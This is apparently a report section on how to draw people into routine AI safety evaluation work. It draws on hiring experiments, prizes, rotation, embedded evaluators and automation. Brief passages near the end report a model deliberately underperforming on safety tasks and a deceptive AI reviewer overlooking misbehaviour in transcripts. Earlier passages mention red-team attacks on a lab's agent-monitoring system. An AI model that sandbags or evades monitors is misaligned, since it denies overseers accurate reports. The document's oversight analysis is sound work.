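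## Whether appeals to a mission widen the pool or divert it

An evaluation organization that can't offer shares can still tell applicants that the work matters, which costs almost nothing. This may widen the pool by attracting people who would never have done safety work. It may also divert people from plain safety jobs to ones more obviously connected to the mission. A student who had planned to build test suites might read that the field exists to protect humanity's future, and apply to work on aligning superintelligence instead.

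One campaign can do both. The numbers in this example are invented, and they count qualified people who want each kind of job.

| | Evaluation | Grander safety jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the campaign | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| People new to safety work | +10 | +30 | +40 |
| People who switch between safety jobs | −15 | +15 | 0 |
| With the campaign | 45 | 145 | 190 |

The campaign brings 40 more people into safety work and leaves evaluation with five fewer. The change in evaluation is the number of newcomers times the share who choose it, minus the number who would have done it anyway times the share who switch:

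40 × 0.25 − 50 × 0.30 = −5

If the newcomers make the same choices, evaluation ends up with fewer people whenever more than 20% of the original 50 switch. If the same 15 people switch, evaluation grows only when more than 37.5% of the newcomers choose it. An organizer who counted only new arrivals would call the campaign a success whether evaluation grew or shrank.

These are candidates, not hires. If evaluators have only 40 places, the diversion costs them little except some choice.

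### Service or a career in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created a new job, the community health assistant, and wanted two in each of 167 rural communities. Officials hoped that a civil-service career would attract skilled people, but worried that it would put off those who cared most about their neighbors. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested this by randomly dividing 48 districts into two groups. Recruitment posters in one group read "gain skills and boost your career", while those in the other read "Want to serve your community?" Everyone hired then heard the same facts about promotion and trained together for a year, so differences in their later work should come mainly from who had applied and been chosen.

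The career posters didn't attract significantly more or fewer applicants. Those who applied had better exam results, and 25% were aiming for a higher-ranked job, compared with 19% in the other districts. On average they also seemed to care a little less about the community, though that difference could be due to chance. The highest-ranked applicants showed no such difference, and the hiring panels mostly chose from that group.

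The people hired through the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centers. About 21% of young children in the other areas were underweight. The share was about 5 percentage points lower where the career recruits worked, though this estimate is less certain.

Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what able people could do instead. Suppose that the job's pay is worth 60 to anyone, that career prospects add 20 for those who know about them, and that nobody values helping the community at more than 50. People apply if the total is higher than the value of their best alternative:

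| Value of the best alternative | Who applies after the service poster | Who applies after the career poster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | People who value helping at more than 40 | People who value helping at more than 20 |
| 120 | Nobody | People who value helping at more than 40 |

The most able people have the alternative worth 120. After the service poster, a panel selecting for ability can choose only among people whose alternative is worth 100, all of whom value helping at more than 40. After the career poster, it can choose the most able people, who also value helping at more than 40, so it gains ability without losing concern for the community. A panel that picked applicants at random after the career poster would do worse, because it would hire some people who value helping at only 25.

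The service poster appealed to prestige as well as to a mission, since it also offered the chance to be "a respected leader in your community". When new recruits divided 50 beans among the benefits they expected from the job, those hired through the service posters put 5.9% of their beans on respect and status, compared with 3.7% for the career group.

### High earnings in Uganda

A study of a similar job in Uganda found nearly the opposite. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women to check on pregnant women and new mothers, give health advice and sell goods such as soap and pain relievers for a small profit. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that advertising higher earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated women from applying, and that women with this motivation stayed longer and did better work.

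Earnings in the job varied so much that BRAC could truthfully advertise very different figures. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some leaflets advertised earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), some up to 30,000 ($9), and some at least 7,000 ($2). The highest figure drew about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two. Women with experience volunteering in health care were less likely to apply when the figure was high. After two years, women recruited with the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the lowest. J-PAL describes this as a 72% higher dropout rate, implying that about 33% of the high-figure recruits had left, compared with about 19% of the low-figure recruits.

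The leaflets apparently changed what people thought the job was, and the high pay figure made it look more like selling. Among women who only answered questions about the job, 40.3% of the comparison group thought that earning money came before social goals, and the highest pay figure raised this by 6.9 percentage points. *Does higher pay always attract better candidates?* (Deserranno, 2015), an earlier account, reports no change in expectations about working hours or difficulty.

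Some of the women may have quit because their pay disappointed them. A recruit who had read about earning 200,000 shillings but earned only 30,000 had reason to leave, however much she cared about health. Ashraf and colleagues note that Deserranno's recruits left more often when they earned less than they had expected. But most of those who left had also given nothing when asked to make a private donation to a health charity, so weaker motivation probably played a part.

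### Cash or a chance to make a difference in Britain

For *How Do Nascent Social Entrepreneurs Respond to Rewards?*, Ganguli, Huysentruyt and Le Coq (2020) worked with a British agency that gives grants to people starting social enterprises (businesses with a social purpose). The agency emailed 431 people who had expressed interest to invite full applications. The emails were identical except for one passage, which was about either making a difference, a cash award of up to £5,000, or one-to-one support worth roughly as much. Every winner received both the money and the support.

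Of the people who read about making a difference, 71% applied. Sending the cash email instead lowered that rate by 14.5 percentage points, while the support email had no clear effect. Everyone had already described their plans, so Ganguli and colleagues could also see who had stayed away. The cash email discouraged people who had written more about collective aims and attracted those who had written more about money.

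Applicants who received the cash or support email were about 14 percentage points more likely to win a grant, perhaps because they put more effort into the form. The cash group wrote about 31 more words on recognition they had already received. A year later, though, winners from the cash group were spending almost eight hours a week less on their ventures than winners who had read about making a difference, and had helped fewer people find jobs.

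The evidence about later performance is thin. Only 64 of the 95 winners answered the final survey, and Ganguli and colleagues call the statistical significance of their estimates "overall quite weak". The same emails had no effect on average in a smaller group applying for grants of up to £20,000. Applicants may read the terms more closely when more is at stake, so that one sentence in an email has little effect.

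### Why the career appeal worked better

The advertisements in Zambia offered a different reward from those in Uganda and Britain. An ambitious Zambian could become a nurse or a clinical officer and still treat patients, so wanting a career was compatible with wanting to help. In Uganda the higher earnings came from selling, and in Britain the email drew recipients' attention to cash when they were planning to do good.

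The employers also differed in how selective they could be. Zambia received an average of 7.4 applications per post, and its panels gave exam results a lot of weight. BRAC had two or three candidates for each vacancy and couldn't turn away many of those who had come for the money. The British agency had about three full applications per grant, but a polished form was a poor guide to how hard someone would work afterward.

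If this is right, an evaluator with good tests of ability can safely mention pay and promotion. METR gives many candidates a paid work trial of about two days, from which it learns far more than it would from a form. It might still hire skilled people who intend to leave. Ashraf and colleagues found no difference in retention after 18 months, but they warn that attracting people who expect to move on is a bigger problem where an employer needs them to stay. That warning applies to evaluation if, as one critic of a move from METR to OpenAI feared, a job at an evaluator becomes a route into the labs.

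### Whether elite researchers would respond in the same way

Just over half of the Zambians qualified for the health job had done no paid work in the previous year. By contrast, a researcher choosing between METR and Anthropic has two good salaries on offer and can talk to someone who works at each. Deserranno's explanation depends on applicants knowing little about the job, so an appeal to the mission should matter less to this researcher than to a physics student who has never heard of METR. Many senior hires also begin with a colleague's recommendation, so the candidate may never see an advertisement.

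The explanation for Zambia could apply more strongly to AI, because Ashraf and colleagues expect career appeals to help more where private employers pay a great deal for ability, as AI companies do. An able researcher who gives up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in shares to test models probably cares about the result. But each community in Zambia hired from its own residents, so it didn't compete with the others for candidates. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the labs' safety teams want many of the same people, so a better advertisement from one may just take candidates from another.

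Two other experiments involved people closer to AI researchers. Guzman, Oh and Sen (2020), in *What Motivates Innovative Entrepreneurs?*, sent messages about a competition run at MIT to more than 14,000 entrepreneurs, many of them founders or technical heads of young companies. The messages were about social impact, prize money or, as a neutral comparison, technology. Women and people in more altruistic cultures responded more to social impact than to money, while men and people in less altruistic cultures did the reverse. The money message did about as well as the neutral one, so the differences came mostly from reactions to the social impact message. An appeal to social impact could therefore attract more people from one group and fewer from another.

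Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues ran a randomized trial with a leading technology firm. Advertisements that stressed career advancement attracted more well-qualified applicants, and the firm invited more people to interview. This agrees with the result in Zambia, although the trial compared career advancement with flexible work and did not include an appeal to a mission.

Each of these experiments advertised a single opportunity, which is their main limitation as evidence for the claim about prestige. They can show who came forward, and Ganguli and colleagues could also show who stayed away. None of them offered people both a prestigious job and a plain one and recorded which they chose, so they provide no direct evidence that prestige diverts people from plainer work.

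### What labs and evaluators tell applicants

OpenAI's mission, according to its 2018 charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic describes its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Capability researchers and safety researchers can both believe that their work serves either aim.

METR has a narrower purpose. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents "are on track to lose control of them", and argues that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. Its careers page describes the methods applicants would help develop, such as ways to measure whether AI systems can evade monitoring. The page also mentions that companies and governments have widely used METR's research, which appeals to a desire for recognition as well as usefulness. It lists catered meals and matched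 retirement contributions too, so a candidate could be drawn by the mission, the work, the recognition or the benefits.

Applicants seem to take claims of purpose more seriously from large employers than from small ones. *The Authenticity of Purpose Claims* compared job posts that made strong and weak claims to a purpose. Posts with strong claims received about 50% more applications at firms with more than 1,000 employees, but about 10% more at firms with fewer than 50. If a large lab and a small evaluator would each get 200 applications with a weak claim, then at these rates a strong claim would bring the lab about 300 and the evaluator about 220.

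The figures come from ordinary job posts, and firms that write at length about purpose may differ in other ways. However, in separate experiments with invented employers, people thought a larger firm was more capable of achieving its purpose, and therefore more sincere. This puts METR, with about 35 staff, at a disadvantage, though specialists who know its work won't judge it by its size. When size stayed the same, an affiliation also made a claim more believable, so a small evaluator might benefit from mentioning its partnership with a government institute.

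Appeals to a mission may also lose their effect when every employer makes them. Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, found this pattern with gender-neutral language, which they randomly assigned to about half of 2,535 advertisements on a Latin American job board for technology workers. The share of women among applicants rose by 3.7 percentage points from 14.6% where only about a fifth of similar advertisements used the language, but there was no effect across all the advertisements. Applicants had apparently treated the wording as a clue about the employer, which became less useful for telling employers apart as more of them used it.

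If that applies to missions, a sentence about humanity will do little to help an evaluator recruit if its competitors all have one too. Applicants might learn more from a rule that requires the evaluator to give something up. For example, METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier labs, although many of them are rich and worried about AI.

A credible mission can also save an employer money. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, found that people looking for online freelance work asked for less pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility, though such work is very different from a research career. Still, a nonprofit that hopes idealists will accept lower pay will find it harder to recruit them when a better-paying company also offers a mission.

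### Safety-minded people in companies that race

Critics of the labs think the mission diverts people from safety altogether. In their view, a lab's talk of safety attracts talented and unusually committed people who would never work for an ordinary technology company, but who may end up on a capability team. Even a safety researcher can help the lab sell more, because customers want models that behave. The extra revenue pays for stronger models, and rivals speed up to match them.

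Benton writes that many former colleagues at Anthropic are deeply afraid of what their work could lead to. Evan Hubinger, Benton's manager there, has worked on these problems for almost a decade and puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Benton doesn't accuse these colleagues of bad faith, because they feel trapped in the race.

People usually reply that safety work needs access to the strongest models. Anthropic has long argued that some dangers appear only in very capable systems, so someone has to study them there. This argument is strong for some kinds of work. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's researchers translated its internal activity into text, which required access to internals the public can't inspect. Engineers who build safeguards into products also have to work at the companies that make those products.

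Other safety work can be done outside the labs. Cammarata studied the neurons of an openly available model, and METR evaluates frontier models with access and computing credits that the companies provide. But a company can refuse or limit access, while its staff see new models early. Access is therefore a good reason for some safety researchers to join labs, but it doesn't justify the choice of an engineer who joined for the mission and now makes training runs faster.

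For that engineer, the question is who would otherwise have had the job. Suppose that a lab's mission attracts 100 people who would have stayed away from an ordinary AI company, and that 30 join safety teams and 70 join capability teams. If the lab could have filled every post with people who were 10% less productive, the mission has added

capability: 70 × 0.10 = 7 people's work
safety: 30 × 0.10 = 3 people's work

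If good safety researchers are harder to replace, and the next-best candidates would have achieved only 60% as much, the gain in safety is 30 × 0.40 = 12. These numbers are invented, and reasonable people would choose very different ones. The calculation also leaves out what the 100 people would have done elsewhere. If ten of the safety researchers would otherwise have worked for independent evaluators, the evaluators would lose some of the work that the lab gains.

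The two sides also disagree about how cautious employees affect a lab. They might persuade it to delay a dangerous release, or they might make it look responsible without changing its plans. Appeals to a mission could therefore matter a great deal even if they never changed the total number of safety researchers, because they would change where those researchers worked.

### An experiment on the choice of safety jobs

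There seems to be no published study of how mission framing affects recruitment for AI safety. An experiment would need people who hadn't yet chosen a job and a list of real vacancies, including test maintenance, test design and alignment theory. Researchers would first ask everyone what work they expected to apply for, then randomly send them one of three descriptions of the same list:

- the tasks, pay and location only
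- the same facts with an appeal to protect humanity's future
- the same facts with an account of how one routine test led a lab to fix a weakness

A year later, the researchers would find out where everyone worked, including those who never applied, and compare how many people each message had brought into safety work from outside and how many it had moved from evaluation to more ambitious work. The third description matters because a mission can be modest. If it drew people to maintaining tests and the appeal to humanity's future didn't, evaluators could still appeal to purpose, but a more specific one.

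The study would have to be large. Suppose that 4% of people apply for evaluation jobs after the plain description, and that the researchers want a good chance of detecting a rise to 6%. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about

16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 1,900 people

or 5,700 for all three. That is several times the number of people who work on AI safety, so most of the sample would have to come from outside the field, where the newcomers would come from anyway.

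A training program could run a cheaper version of this experiment. MATS, for example, could have shown half of its 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 a grand description of the program and the other half a plain one before they chose a track. If 30% normally chose evaluation, a comparison of two groups of about 1,100 could detect a change as small as about 5.5 percentage points. This would show whether the grand description diverted applicants from evaluation, but not whether it widened the pool, because everyone in the sample would already have applied.

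Either study could borrow methods from the earlier experiments. Employers could give all recruits the same information after hiring them, as in Zambia, and then compare their work. Researchers could vary how many people at each university received the grand message, as on the Latin American job board, to see whether its effect faded as the message became common. There are probably too few experienced research leads to study in these ways, though evaluators find those posts the hardest to fill.

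## Organizational designs that bring people to unglamorous work

An employer that can't fill a dull job can advertise it differently or change the job itself. Other fields have spent decades redesigning such jobs, and each design removes a particular obstacle, such as a lack of recognition, pay, places or experience. Hardly anyone has tested these designs in AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from those other fields.

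### A place to publish evaluations

Before 2021, researchers who built a dataset had little chance of publishing it at NeurIPS. Joaquin Vanschoren and Serena Yeung, who set up a separate track for datasets and benchmarks that year, wrote that the conference had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year that mainly proposed a new dataset. In 2024 the track accepted about 460 papers. The track's papers had separate proceedings at first, but since 2022 they have appeared with the main conference papers, so an employer who counts NeurIPS papers will normally count them too.

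For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track and made evaluation a subject of study in its own right. The call for papers invites audits, reproductions of earlier evaluations and negative results, and authors don't need to introduce a model or outperform anyone. A tester who finds a faulty answer key in a popular benchmark can now publish that finding at a leading conference.

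The track clearly gives people more credit for evaluation. It is harder to tell whether the track has brought more people into the work, because some of the 460 papers would otherwise have gone to other conferences, and NeurIPS itself grew quickly in the same years. Many of the papers also measure or improve capabilities. The call for papers explicitly includes reinforcement-learning environments, so someone who builds tasks for training stronger models can earn the same credit as someone who tests whether models deceive.

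Some of the rules are also a poor fit for safety testing. Datasets in accepted papers must be public by the time the final version is due, which is a problem for evaluators who have to keep their questions secret. In 2026, full papers were due on May 6 and decisions came on September 24, by which time a newer model may have replaced the one tested. Somebody who runs last year's tests on this year's model would also struggle to show that the work "meaningfully changes, strengthens, or enables" evaluation, as the call requires.

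### Prizes and the topics that win them

A prize can reach people who never read the winning paper, because it tells a whole field what its senior members admire. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined what happened to topics after someone won a prize for work on them. They covered more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines and compared each prizewinning topic with similar topics that had not won. Over the next five to ten years, the prizewinning topics had:

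- 40% more papers
- 33% more citations
- 37% more new entrants
- 47% more new star scientists

Topics with a prize attracted about 37% more newcomers than comparable topics without one, and kept 55% more of the scientists already working on them. Differences in funding didn't account for the growth.

The prizes may not have caused these differences. Prize committee members know about unpublished results, new instruments and which laboratories are hiring, none of which appears in a topic's past publications, so they might be good at choosing topics that are about to grow quickly. Jin and colleagues found more growth where the prize was for recent research, which fits either explanation. Fresh recognition may attract people, or committees that reward recent work may be choosing subjects that are already exciting. A funder could learn more by awarding prizes to a randomly chosen half of a group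 of equally good topics, though few committees would agree to that.

Prizes may also draw winners away from the work being rewarded. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics with contenders with similar records who didn't win. The winners published less afterward, partly because they began to explore unfamiliar subjects. A tester who wins a prize might likewise use the new reputation to leave testing.

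For routine work, the greater difficulty is that a prize has very few winners. If 500 people maintain test suites and one of them wins $100,000 each year, the average maintainer can expect $200 a year. That won't influence anyone's career unless peers also start to think better of the other 499. A committee that judges evaluations will be tempted to honor whoever found the most alarming failure, who probably had plenty of attention already.

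### A limit on routine work

Google had a similar problem staffing the team that keeps its services running. Ben Treynor Sloss, who built the team from 2003, described the solution in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers. Google hired software engineers for the team and capped their routine work, such as answering alerts and making manual fixes, at half their time. The engineers spent the rest writing software, much of it to make the routine work unnecessary. If a service needed more attention than the cap allowed, they sent some of the work back to the service's developers.

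The hiring standard is part of the design because it shows that operations isn't where weaker engineers end up. Treynor Sloss wrote that 50% to 60% of the team had passed Google's ordinary hiring process for software engineers. The others had come very close and knew things most developers don't, such as how networks work internally. Engineers could also transfer between operations and development, so a few years in operations didn't rule out a career in development.

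A frontier lab could treat testing in the same way. Suppose it has eight testers and that repeating old tests on every new version of a model takes 60% of their time. The work and the limit are

routine testing: 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 people's work
allowed under the cap: 8 × 0.5 = 4 people's work

The team that trains the models would have to do the remaining 0.8 itself, which would give it a reason to produce fewer versions or help automate the tests. But people who want to release a model would then be running some of its safety tests, so the testers would have to keep running the most important ones themselves.

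An independent evaluator can promise its staff half their time for research, but it has no development team to take back the work that doesn't fit in the other half. That work would go to contractors or AI agents, or nobody would do it.

Google's account is thorough and unusually candid, but it comes from the people who ran the system and has no comparison group. In a chapter of the same book, Vivek Rau reported that engineers spent an average of about 33% of their time on repetitive manual work, but some put their own share at 80%, so the cap didn't protect everyone. Treynor Sloss called hiring a continual challenge, because the team wanted the same candidates as the development teams and few people had both sets of skills. A respected job with interesting problems can still be hard to fill if it requires a rare combination of skills, and METR seems to be in that position.

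### Taking turns, and careers for managers

Rotation spreads the dull work over more people. If each alignment researcher at a lab spent six months on the testing team every few years, nobody would have to choose evaluation as a career, and far more people would know how to do it. The US National Science Foundation similarly borrows scientists from universities for up to four years to help run its grant programs, after which they can go back to their own research.

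The main cost is training. If newcomers need two months to become useful, the share of their time that goes on learning is

six-month rotation: 2/6 ≈ 33%
two-year rotation: 2/24 ≈ 8%

Rotation also requires experienced staff to teach each newcomer, and many safety organizations are already short of supervisors. Two-year rotations waste less time but keep researchers away from their own projects for longer. Rotation is probably easier inside a lab than between a lab and an independent evaluator, because a visiting tester who expects to return to the lab next year has good reason to avoid antagonizing it. There seems to be no study of whether people who rotate through AI testing stay, come back later or just wait for the rotation to end.

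A career path for research managers would address the shortage of supervisors more directly. Someone who spends their time helping six junior researchers get unstuck may finish the year with no paper of their own. An employer could let such people reach the same rank and salary as its best scientists and judge them by how their staff develop.

There is fairly good evidence that managers affect whether employees stay. In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, Hoffman and Tadelis (2021) found that employees at a large technology company were less likely to quit under managers whom employees rated highly. The pattern held among workers who changed managers. Better-rated managers didn't consistently improve most other outcomes, but keeping experienced people would by itself be a large benefit for METR or a lab's safety team.

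The design fails if employers use management as a reward for research. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied salespeople at 131 firms and found that the firms gave sales too much weight in promotions and passed over candidates who would probably have managed better. An AI safety organization that reserves its management posts for its best-known authors may make the same mistake. It would have a mediocre supervisor in place of a good researcher, and junior staff would again learn that research earns respect.

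### Funding that allows for failure

Short grants favor projects with quick results, so the obvious remedy is longer grants. The best-known study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), compared 73 biologists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people instead of projects. It reviews them about every five years, is lenient at the first review, and reduces its support gradually if it decides not to renew.

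After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso estimated that the institute's scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment, as one would expect from people who take more risks. Their topics also changed in ways that suggest they were exploring.

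The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, and it may have spotted promise that their publication records didn't show. Its appointments also bring generous funding and considerable prestige, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from patience. A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a simulated lemonade stand under randomly assigned pay schemes. People paid only for their performance in the later rounds explored more and were more likely to find the best way to run the stand than people paid for performance throughout.

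These studies make a decent case for giving someone like Wentworth's Alice five years instead of six months. But the institute's biologists used their freedom to try something new, and a tester with the same freedom might do the same instead of keeping old tests running. Long-term funding could still help with unglamorous problems that are also difficult, such as measuring very rare failures.

Routine work on shared tools may need a different kind of organization. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Marblestone et al., 2022) proposed focused research organizations, which employ a full-time team for several years to build one tool or dataset that many researchers need. Universities reward this work poorly because doctoral students need theses and professors need papers. The tool may also need a dozen engineers and a project manager, whom a separate organization can hire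 at salaries above the university scale and judge by whether the tool works.

One of these organizations, the Lean FRO, has developed the Lean proof checker since 2023. Mathematicians get the credit for what they prove with Lean, while other people fix its bugs. An equivalent for AI safety might maintain the software that evaluators use to run and score their tests, so that METR and the UK AI Security Institute don't each have to build their own.

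Focused research organizations are too few and too new to compare fairly with university projects, and the ones that found funding were presumably the most promising. Their limited lifespan is also a problem for AI evaluation work. A brain map stays useful after the team that made it disbands, but a test suite needs someone to replace its questions once models have learned them. Unless a funder has agreed to pay for this dull upkeep, the organization may close just as it becomes necessary.

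### Evaluators inside the labs

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work for an independent organization but get some of the access that draws safety researchers to the labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents similar to what the developer's own employees have, usually from a desk in its offices.

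Embedding outside evaluators in labs could make evaluation jobs more attractive by giving evaluators experience that previously required a job at a lab, and more interesting things to examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who can follow a model through training investigate causes, instead of mostly working through a checklist after receiving the finished model a week before its release.

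The early visits were short. METR sent one employee to spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The Hugging Face investigation included only six days at OpenAI's offices, and according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved.

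On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a larger arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements differ a good deal:

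| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk assessors have | Selected models, training records and pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

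OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages. Only two seemed free to talk to employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

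The agreement with Goodfire is closer to consulting. Goodfire will study the inside of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called it contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. The work may well make the models safer, but it does little to inform the public.

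#### What METR could publish

The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An assessor under Anthropic's control would probably have left out this disagreement.

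However, readers couldn't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, so the public learned roughly how much was withheld.

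Redaction brings back part of the recruitment problem, because assessors may do the best work of their careers on evidence that outsiders will never see. The right to publish a conclusion gives the organization credit, but junior team members may have little to show their next employer. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter and only a narrow right to redact, which would help with recruitment as well as accountability.

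Embedding also takes up a large share of a small organization's staff. Six people are about a sixth of METR's 35 staff. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI, and it had 19 technical staff in the 2025 headcount, though it may have grown since. People embedded in one lab can't test another lab's models at the same time. At first, the design leaves fewer evaluators for other work, but over several years it could increase their supply by making the jobs more attractive and training the people who hold them. Nobody has yet reported whether more people apply to an evaluation organization once it can offer this access.

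#### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. Gyges disputes the comparison because a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The difference also matters for careers, since a graduate who becomes a bank examiner joins an established profession with legal powers, while an embedded assessor's job depends on an agreement that a new chief executive might cancel.

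Banking also provides evidence on what happens when the people who check an industry can earn more by joining it. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of online résumés to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when the industry was booming, and over the years they stayed in regulation for shorter periods, especially the better educated. AI companies are booming now, so evaluation organizations should expect to lose people for as long as the boom lasts.

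Movement into the industry doesn't necessarily make examiners lenient. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators moved to private jobs in periods of strict enforcement, whereas one would expect fewer to move if they were doing banks favors in return for jobs. They think the pattern better fits a "schooling" explanation, in which people learn complicated rules as regulators and banks then pay for that knowledge. On this view, strict examination makes an examiner more employable. A few years at a regulator can help a young lawyer's career, and the prospect of a later job at a lab could similarly help an evaluation organization recruit.

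Patent examiners give more reason to worry. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient toward other firms they might have wanted to work for. Examiners decide cases largely alone, and it is hard to tell whether a borderline decision was wrong. An assessor who judges whether a lab's monitoring is good enough has similar discretion.

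A waiting period is the usual safeguard. US law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the job, from working for a bank they recently examined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts among its protocols, and Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. These rules protect independence but make recruitment harder, because some candidates want the job partly as a step toward a lab. An evaluation organization might have to pay more to make up for a year's wait.

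Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them, according to EconoTimes. Government funding could make the jobs more secure, but it wouldn't immediately produce experienced evaluators. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that access is of limited use to reviewers who lack expertise in the system they are assessing.

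### Giving the routine work to machines

AI agents might do some of the safety work that researchers don't want to do. They are best suited to tasks with a numerical score that anyone can verify, which *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls "number-go-up tasks". Examples include making a model harder to trick into giving forbidden answers, and auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another has to find it. Because the score is easy to check, people can delegate these tasks even to an AI system they don't fully trust.

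People still have to choose which scores are worth improving, imagine how a system might cause harm, and interpret surprising results. Some questions have no convenient score, such as whether a safety method will still work on smarter models. Automation would remove much of the work that people find dull and leave the more interesting part, much as Google's engineers write software to avoid manual fixes. This may raise the standing of evaluation more than a prize would, because people are less likely to look down on the work that remains.

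Frmsaul wants the field to build one large benchmark of safety research, partly so that labs will compete to top it. This would use the labs' desire for recognition to improve safety tools, and building the benchmark is the sort of evaluation work that machine learning researchers already admire. But labs that train their models to score well on it may get models that are good only at the listed tasks. Someone would have to keep adding new ones, and people tend to neglect that kind of maintenance.

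A more serious worry is that an AI system may do badly on purpose. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. People can detect this from a score if they know roughly how well the model should do. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to notice when an agent has read thousands of records and reports that it found nothing.

Suppose 1,000 transcripts include ten in which a model misbehaved. An AI reviewer flags 48, of which eight are real cases, and misses two. A person now has to read 48 transcripts instead of 1,000, which saves an enormous amount of time. To find out whether the reviewer missed anything, the person also reads 100 of the 952 it passed. The chance of finding at least one of the two missed cases is

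1 − (852/952) × (851/951) ≈ 20%

So four times out of five the check finds nothing and the reviewer looks perfect. A novice lacks the judgment to decide whether 100 is enough, or which transcripts a deceptive reviewer would be most likely to pass over.

People normally develop that judgment by reading many transcripts. An organization that leaves most of the reading to AI agents could still train newcomers by having them work through some cases by hand and compare their answers with the agents', though this would take supervisors' time.

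### Which shortage each design would treat

The ratings in this table concern how well each design would relieve a shortage of people in AI safety. A design with good evidence from biomedicine or software may still get a low rating.

| Design | Cause of shortage it would treat | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publication track for evaluations | Too little recognition for designing and criticizing tests | Weak to moderate: the track publishes far more such papers, but may not have brought in more people |
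| Prizes | Too little recognition for a topic | Moderate that topics grow after a prize, weak that the prize is the cause |
| Cap on routine work, with an equal hiring standard | Low standing and dull tasks | Weak: Google's own account, without a comparison group |
| Rotation | Too few people with testing experience | Weak: precedents but no measured effect |
| Careers for research managers | Too few supervisors | Moderate that good managers keep staff, untested in AI safety |
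| Long, failure-tolerant funding | Neglect of hard problems with slow results | Moderate for ambitious research, very weak for routine testing |
| Focused research organizations | Too few well-paid posts for building shared tools | Weak: few examples, all recent |
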